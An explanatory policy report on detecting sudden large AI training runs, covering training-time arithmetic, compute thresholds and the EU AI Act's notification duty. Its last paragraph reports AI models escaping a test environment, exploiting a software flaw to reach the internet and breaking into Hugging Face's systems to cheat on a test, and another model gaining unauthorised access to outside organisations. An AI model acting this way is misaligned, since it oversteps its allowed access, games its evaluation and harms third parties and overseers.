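# Detecting a sudden large AI training run: thresholds, reporting and cloud customer checks

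## What a large training run is and how quickly one can be finished

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the system's output for a given input. A training run is the continuous computation that fits those numbers to data, or that improves them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program or a person rewards the better attempts. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips working together, and the finished model's abilities depend heavily on how much computation went into it. Much of the effort to oversee the most advanced AI therefore starts with finding out who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

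A compute holder is a company or state that controls a large number of AI chips, owned or rented. Some holders have enough chips to start a training run far larger than any they have done before without buying more. Whether an authority would learn of such a run soon enough to respond depends first on how long the run lasts, which we can estimate fairly well with simple arithmetic.

### Training and inference

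Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical proposal for policing large runs, describes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them across many chips, which must exchange results constantly. The developer also saves copies of the weights during the run. An interrupted run can resume from the latest copy, and a copy from late in the run may already be a useful model.

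Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The weights stay fixed and, as Shavit notes, the chips need far less communication with one another than in training, but the hardware is largely the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's fixed supply of chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. At full speed, the imagined laboratory puts half its computing into stronger models and 5 per cent into safety, leaving 45 per cent for customers. Those shares are assumptions, but they illustrate that an organisation with a large business serving users also has a large reserve of chips it could turn to training, if it can accept the lost revenue and the links between the chips are fast enough.

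Training and inference are less clearly separate than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, the model generates large numbers of attempts, so inference becomes part of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focused on pre-training, the first long phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, but warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training or inference.

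### From FLOP to days

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) is an amount of work, comparable to the length of a journey. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. For a training run the two are linked as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

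Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak speed that the run achieves. It always falls well short of 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because something is usually broken in a cluster of many thousands of chips.

Chip speed is commonly measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer NVIDIA. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit number formats common in training, but a footnote gives half that speed without sparsity, a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero. Without the shortcut, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second, or nearly 10^15 FLOP/s, the value Shavit uses. Any mixture of chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

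Take 100,000 H100-equivalents and assume a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP every second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. The same calculation for other clusters and other totals gives:

| H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
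| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The 40 per cent utilisation is an assumption, but even at 20 per cent the run would finish in just under six days. Shavit assumes full utilisation, to be on the safe side, which would cut the time from 2.9 days to 28 hours. The choice of number format matters about as much. The datasheet lists 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 16-bit, so a developer whose model tolerates the lower precision could finish in as little as half the time. Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would repeat in a little over two hours.

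These durations are shorter than the literature on verification usually assumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of computing as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, which fairly describes how developers have mostly worked. But it also notes that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. An organization with that many chips needs months only for the very largest runs it can do. A run ten or a hundred times smaller takes days, and may still be very large by the standards of a law written a few years earlier.

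Growth in the stock of chips makes this worse, because a run of any fixed size takes less time. Gan assumes that installed computing doubles every six months. At that pace, a run that takes 29 days now would take about a week a year from now. The largest runs need not get shorter, because developers have been enlarging them too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computation used for frontier models has also doubled about every six months. But a threshold stays fixed until somebody revises it, so runs that just reach it will get shorter.

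### What makes a run sudden

In a sudden run, an organization uses chips it already has for one training run much larger than its earlier ones. The obvious reason to do this is a research breakthrough. For example, a laboratory might be using its chips for dozens of experiments and a customer business when one experiment reveals a training method that keeps improving with scale. The laboratory would then have a strong incentive to stop its other work and use the whole cluster for that method.

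Data centre construction usually gives early warning of a large training run, because it takes a long time and is hard to hide. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), drawing on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site at twelve. The paper's representative threat is a state outside an agreement that starts well behind and must first acquire the chips. A holder whose chips are already running gives no such warning, because construction was finished earlier, perhaps years earlier and for ordinary commercial reasons.

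Even a sudden run takes longer than the formula suggests, because the formula covers only computing time. Before a run starts, engineers must prepare data, adapt their code to the full cluster and try the method at smaller scales, and large runs often hit problems in their first days. How long this takes depends on how much the planned run differs from what the team has done before. A developer that routinely trains large models will already have done most of the preparation. The breakthrough may also reduce the work because, as Shavit points out, better algorithms lower the amount of computation that a given capability requires.

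An outsider could notice a run at several moments, which differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose a holder of 100,000 H100-equivalents plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. It bought the chips months or years ago, and the purchase shows that it could do such a run, but not whether or when it will. It decides to go ahead perhaps a few weeks before the start, and only insiders know. The run begins on day 0 and looks much like any other large job. It passes 10^25 FLOP late on day 3 and ends on day 29.

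The company that trained a model can start using it internally within hours of the end of training, or earlier if an intermediate copy is good enough. It may release the model to outsiders months later or not at all. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone who examines only public AI products will miss whatever a developer deploys privately.

Nothing changes in the data centre when a training run passes a threshold, and until then the run is indistinguishable from a smaller one that will stop short of it. The time left afterwards depends on how far past the threshold the developer plans to go. The run of 10^26 FLOP has 26 days left when it passes 10^25, but it would have only about seven hours left if the developer planned to stop at 1.1 × 10^25.

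### Warning time and timely detection

Warning time is the interval between an authority learning of a run and the end of that run, and it is negative if the authority learns afterwards. Suppose the authority learns of a run ten days after it starts. If the run uses 100,000 chips and a total of 10^26 FLOP, the warning time is 19 days. With a million chips and the same total, it is minus seven days, even though the holder reported no later.

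A positive warning time may still be too short to use, because the authority has to establish what is happening, decide what to do, and get its decision obeyed. Baker and colleagues list steps that a verifier could take on an ambiguous sign, from requesting clarification through focused investigation to demanding that clusters pause, and a cautious official would want to take them roughly in that order. Gan calculates a similar "response window" for rival states by subtracting the delay in mounting a reply from the time a rival's secret programme needs to catch up. In that model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over the first two years of a pause because both sides keep adding chips. These numbers are illustrative and concern whole research programmes more than single runs, but the same subtraction applies to a three-day run, which would finish before an authority that needs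 a week to act could stop it.

The end of the run is a sensible point to count towards because an authority can in principle have the chips stopped before then, but has far fewer options afterwards. Once the run ends, the model exists as a file, and Shavit notes that its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on far more modest hardware.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It aims to inspect often enough to discover a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, a principle called timely detection (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could be made into a weapon, and carries out some inspections at random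 times.

The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one device, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium. "Conversion time" is the time needed to turn a material into finished metal components: seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months if the material is still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built all the necessary plants and tested its processes. An authority planning for a sudden training run would likewise do best to assume that the data and code are ready, and to count the time from when the chips start running.

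A holder of 100,000 H100-equivalents can complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in three days, which is shorter than the IAEA's conversion time for any material on its list. Monthly inspections would usually miss such a run while it was under way, though they would be frequent enough for a holder of 10,000 chips attempting 10^26 FLOP, which would take most of a year. The nuclear system has not fully solved this problem either. Its shortest routine inspection interval, a month, is longer than its shortest conversion times, and Baker reports critics' complaint that the intervals are out of date because enrichment has become faster.

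*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the same parallel through "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, but describes it as imperfect. The paper's example is the public release of a model's weights, which would let people with modest skills skip the computation altogether and has no nuclear counterpart. Another difference matters at least as much for timing. An inspector can discover that plutonium has been diverted by carefully counting what is left in the store, but chips used for a forbidden run are still in their racks afterwards. Counting them later can't show that the run took place unless someone has kept trustworthy records of what the chips did.

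Shavit's scheme depends on such records, which the chips' own software would make. In its basic form, it aims to detect a run within about a month after the run ends. To catch a run in progress, Shavit suggests setting the trigger at a fraction of the actual limit and sampling chips on a rolling basis. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the trigger is a tenth of that, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches the trigger after seven hours and the limit about 62 hours later. No trigger can give more warning than the length of the run, so anyone who wants more must learn of the decision to start the run or the preparations for it.

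### Where the chips are

Who could notice a training run depends on where the holder's chips are and who operates them. If the holder trains in its own cluster, its staff and anyone they tell will know about the run, but there may be no outside party that can observe it.

According to Ansari, cloud providers already record the type of chips a customer rents, the hours used, the network layout and the power draw, for billing and fraud detection. These records are enough to spot a customer who suddenly occupies tens of thousands of linked chips. They don't cover clusters that developers own, and each provider has records only of its own customers' use, so a customer who splits the work among several providers looks smaller to each. Splitting a run used to make it much less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which links chips at separate sites, to let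 groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

When the chips are abroad, whether owned or rented, a second government is involved. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud provider or host government to spot a violation sooner than an international inspector would, given proper channels for reporting it. This helps the authority in the chip holder's home country only if the host government is looking for violations and is willing to share what it finds within the few days a run may take.

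## How compute thresholds are set and counted

Most rules on advanced AI apply only above a certain amount of computing, which lets governments leave small developers alone. Lawmakers have used two kinds of threshold. A model threshold applies to the total computation used to train one model, measured in FLOP. A capacity threshold applies to the combined speed of the chips that someone possesses or provides, measured in FLOP/s or a similar unit, whatever the chips are used for.

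### What each kind of threshold can reveal

A model threshold applies to the training run itself. If the developer complies, the authority learns which company is training which model and roughly how much computing is going into it. But usually only the developer can count the computing used, and the total may not pass the threshold until the run is nearly over.

A holder crosses a capacity threshold when it installs or rents the chips, often long before any large run. An authority could use capacity thresholds to list the organizations able to start a large run at short notice and decide which to watch. It would need another source to find out when a run begins, because a holder's capacity doesn't change when it moves 100,000 chips from serving customers to training a model.

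| Rule | Kind | Threshold | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of "systemic risk" | Model | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Model | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Model | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted |
| Anthropic's recommendation for large developers | Model | 10^25 FLOP | Proposed |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Model | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked |
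| US Executive Order 14110 | Capacity | 10^20 FLOP/s | Revoked |
| US export rule on remote access, November 2026 | Capacity | 12 million TPP | In force |

The European compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Training on 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the European threshold in three days and the other in a month.

Officials chose these numbers with the models of 2023 in mind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU threshold was therefore just below the largest models of the day, while the American one was well above them. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order.

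The two capacity thresholds are much further apart. The higher one, 10^20 FLOP/s, is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The lower one is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. A register based on the lower threshold would include many operators who couldn't carry out a sudden run on their own, while one based on the higher threshold would leave out a holder of 50,000 H100s, who can reach 10^25 FLOP in six days.

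### Two ways to count

The most detailed official instructions for counting are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers may use either of two methods.

The hardware method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.33 billion chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

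The architecture method starts from the model. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chips use each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. This gives a simple approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

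For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would finish this run in 11 days and pass the EU threshold on the third day. The approximation holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer counts only those active parameters.

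The method affects who can count the compute. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before a large pre-training run, so it can calculate the total in advance. The EU's duty to notify relies on this. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because a team may continue training for as long as the model improves. An outsider rarely knows the number of parameters or tokens, but one who knew how many chips were running and for how long could use the hardware method, guessing only the utilisation.

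Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so if a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure may be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so the threshold does not account for the time a developer saves by using 8-bit arithmetic.

### What goes into the total

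Modern models go through several stages of training, and the total depends heavily on which stages count. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The guidelines don't mention the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, but these are also private data used for training, so the same reasoning would include them, even the failed ones.

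The exclusions are at least as important for a sudden run, because a laboratory could redirect the uncounted computing to a much larger run. Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments or exploratory research that only taught the staff something. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of models it released. Some of the rest, such as generating synthetic data for those models, would count under the European rules, but much of it would not.

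The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, so any later training compute is added to the model's total. A developer with a finished model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the EU threshold without a new pre-training run, by adding 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That would take 100,000 chips about seven hours at 40 per cent utilisation.

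Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission expects most modifications to stay below these limits, which is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning. However, a company could put 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into further training of Llama 3.1 405B, more than the EU threshold for a whole new model, and remain just under the one-third limit.

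California's SB 53 has no such fraction. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Under that wording, a company that started from someone else's model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would seem to reach 10^26 after adding only 5 × 10^24 of its own.

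### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's most recent published list, from mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at 10^25 FLOP or more. Two of them have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. For another 22 models, it believed the figure was under 10^25 but could not rule out a higher one.

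The count has certainly risen since, though nobody has published an equivalent list for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a conservative case of 10 and an aggressive case of 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

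The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. It cost an estimated $490 million and used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in September 2026, although it estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers may have found ways to improve their models with less training compute, or they may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but there isn't enough public information to tell which.

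According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their largest models. Outsiders would need these numbers for either method of counting. The report adds that developers of recent US models have not directly reported training compute. Of Epoch AI's 33 models, I count nine with high-precision estimates.

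The training compute of many models has been estimated from their benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

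Runs above 10^25 FLOP have clearly become routine for the biggest holders of compute, even without exact numbers. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the site could pass that threshold more than once a day. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in ten hours and 10^26 in just over four days.

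So when such a holder crosses 10^25, an authority learns almost nothing about whether the run is unusual. The planned total would be far more informative, especially alongside the developer's earlier totals, and the EU requires developers to report their estimate to two significant figures. But a run is sudden only in comparison with what the developer has done before, and no threshold in the table depends on that.

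Kumar and Manning looked at one alternative, a threshold that moves with the largest run so far. In their median forecast, a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep rising. This would keep the workload manageable and make each report more meaningful. But the authority would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers currently treat as a trade secret.

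### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Compute thresholds assume that a model's training compute is a fair guide to what it can do. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker challenged that assumption in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024). In a passage that Ansari quotes, Hooker called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and she expected fixed thresholds to fail as a result. Better data and training methods can make a small model as capable as an older, larger one, and developers can also improve a model's answers after training.

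In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and then rely on other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it, and using less of it usually means a less capable model. The early estimate matters most for detecting a run in progress, and tests of a finished model can't provide it.

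Evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had the largest pre-training run of its time, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. A fixed threshold therefore works less well over time, because more models exceed it and the models just below it become more capable.

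The argument for a first filter still holds, but this affects where the threshold should be set. Flagging some harmless models does little harm, since a closer look will clear them. Missing the most capable models is much worse, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses them. McCandlish drew a similar conclusion, and also wanted regulators to consider models' actual capabilities and how far AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, even though it expects the change to cover more of its own models.

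Three developments make the count even less reliable. The first is inference-time compute, which a developer can increase by having a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the EU and US thresholds in Ansari's survey include inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting it. But a harmless model with a hundred million users also uses an enormous amount of inference compute in total, so a regulator would have to count compute per task, which is much harder to observe.

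Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a different gap. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability, but under the Commission's guidelines its total excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The developer must count the compute used to generate private training examples with the larger model, but this is usually a small part of the compute involved.

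Compute used for reinforcement learning mostly counts toward the thresholds, at least in Europe and California. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning requires fewer parameter updates between devices than other training, which makes it easier to run on chips at separate sites. An authority or cloud provider that looks for one large block of tightly linked chips could therefore miss a substantial part of the total.

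How much these weaknesses matter depends on the kind of sudden run. If a holder of a million H100-equivalents trains one model on its whole cluster for a month, the run will reach 10^27 FLOP and pass every model threshold in the table, even if compute is a poor proxy. A breakthrough in efficiency is harder to catch with thresholds. A laboratory that found a method three times as efficient could match a model of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with about 8 × 10^24. The run would take two and a half days on 100,000 chips and would not reach any of those thresholds.

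## The European Union's duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some developers to notify the European Commission of a large training run, in principle before it starts. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. The duty covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It falls on the "provider", the company that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.

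How much warning the Commission gets depends on how early the provider knows the size of the run and whether it intends to offer the model in Europe.

### From the threshold to the notice

Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to them. Because capabilities are hard to judge during training, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless the provider shows otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

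The current text of Article 52, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the notice should contain in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. The guidelines don't list the start date, the expected end date or the location of the chips. A provider that estimated compute from its hardware would probably reveal how many chips it will use and for how long. One that multiplied parameters by training tokens could leave both out, and the Commission would then know the size of the run but not when it would finish.

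A provider can start training the same day it sends the notice, because the Act imposes no waiting period and does not require permission. A provider whose model falls in the class must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

A provider who thinks its model doesn't belong in the class can argue so in the notice. It bears the burden of proving that the model will fall short of the most advanced ones, using actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. A promise of good safeguards is not a valid argument, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none. The standard for comparison rises as the most advanced models improve. A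 provider planning 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could make a reasonable case that its model will be well behind the leaders, while one planning 10^26 would find it much harder.

A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines give no deadline for the decision. For a sudden run, a contested notice is more useful than a plain one because it would contain much more about the model.

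If the Commission becomes aware of a model that a provider should have reported but did not, it can also designate that model. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for not reporting it. Under a separate power, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Only this second power would cover a leading model that a laboratory trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP by using a more efficient method.

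Designation can follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must include a justification and the relevant facts. The panel can therefore issue an alert only after someone has found out about the model and convinced roughly thirty others.

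### Two runs on the same cluster

Recital 112 of the Act is the basis for the idea that notice can come before training. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they don't create duties on their own. The recital's reason for early notice is that training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold.

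Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, it should notify without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, it should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if it finds that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

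The two weeks therefore start when the provider knows, whether or not a chip has started work. For a provider who waits until the last permitted day, the Commission's warning time is:

warning time = days between knowing the total and starting + length of the run − 14

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation passes 10^25 FLOP after 69 hours. In the first case, the developer decides on 1 March to do a run of 10^26 FLOP and reserves the cluster from 1 June. Its notice is due by 15 March, 78 days before training starts. The Commission therefore has 107 days' warning before the run ends on 30 June.

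In the second case, the same developer decides on Monday morning to run a new method on the whole cluster, and starts at 9:00. The run passes 10^25 FLOP at about 6:30 on Thursday morning. If the developer planned to stop at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, training is over by that evening. The developer knew the planned total on Monday, so its notice is due within two weeks of that day, which is ten and a half days after training ended.

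| | Planned run | Sudden run, short | Sudden run, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned total | 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer knows the total | 1 March | Monday, day 0 | Monday, day 0 |
| Training starts | 1 June | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Run passes 10^25 FLOP | 4 June | Thursday, day 3 | Thursday, day 3 |
| Last day for notice | 15 March | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Training ends | 30 June | Thursday, day 3 | Day 29 |
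| Warning time | 107 days | −10.5 days | 15 days |

On this cluster, a developer who decides to train a model and starts the same day can complete a run of up to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP before the notice is due. With a million chips, the limit is 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest on record. A developer with that many chips could therefore finish a run nearly as large as Grok 4's before reporting it, and still meet the deadline.

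The words "without delay" should make the real interval shorter than fourteen days. A notice contains a number and an explanation of it, and a developer that has both has no obvious reason to wait another week. A cooperative company would probably send the notice within a day or two, which would leave the Commission two days even for the short run. But the Act doesn't define "without delay", and the Commission would have trouble punishing a company that used ten of its fourteen days for legal review.

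When a developer "knew" is just as open to argument. Suppose it estimates on Monday that a run will use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to stop on Wednesday afternoon, but then extends the run because the model is still improving. The two-week notification period would start on Wednesday at the earliest. Only the company's internal messages would show whether anyone had expected the extension from the beginning. This situation arises naturally in open-ended reinforcement learning.

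The duty has a larger gap for models that the Commission already knows about. Later training counts as work on the same model, so the provider has already notified, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' instructions on notification call for a second notice when total training compute grows. A company could report a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in spring and put 10^27 FLOP of reinforcement learning into it in autumn without having to notify the Commission again. It would have to keep its technical documentation up to date, but the AI Office sees that documentation only on request. For the largest developers, who have had models above 10^25 FLOP for years, a sudden run of this kind is at least as plausible as a new model trained from scratch.

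### Models that stay off the European market

The Act is a product law, so its duties depend on what a company puts on the European market. A legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains the consequence through three definitions. The term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that an unreleased model has no provider, and that nobody has to notify the Commission about it.

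That reading is hard to reconcile with recital 112, which would be pointless if no duty could arise before release. The Commission resolves the conflict by tying the duty to the developer's intentions. Under its guidelines, companies should give notice if they are training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing" it on the market. Its answers to frequent questions similarly apply the duty to models "to be placed on the EU market". This interpretation is sensible, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. It also makes the duty depend on intentions, which are very hard for an outsider to check. A laboratory that has just found a promising method may not itself know whether it will ever release the result.

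If the developer never intends to offer the model in Europe, it has no duty to notify. But if it supplies the model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product for Europeans, the Commission still regards the original developer as the provider, so the Act applies to it. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the European market, the second company takes on the duties instead.

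According to the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide European claims would be covered, but a laboratory that used a new model only to write research code and design a successor might not be. The Commission could argue that such research is essential to the laboratory's products, but the guidelines contain no example of this kind. Such research is also the most likely first use of a model from a sudden run, since a laboratory that has made a breakthrough has good reason to exploit it privately before competitors learn of it.

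The duty depends on whether a model is placed on the Union market, regardless of where it is trained. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces, applies the Act to anyone placing a general-purpose model on that market, whether established in the Union or elsewhere. An American company training on American chips must therefore notify if it plans a European release, while a company could carry out a 10^26 FLOP run in a data centre in Finland without having to notify if it kept the model out of the European market. A government that trains a model for its own use also has no duty to notify, because the Act's definition of making a model available requires a commercial activity.

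Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The scope of that exemption is now disputed because of a serious incident in July 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's working systems to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

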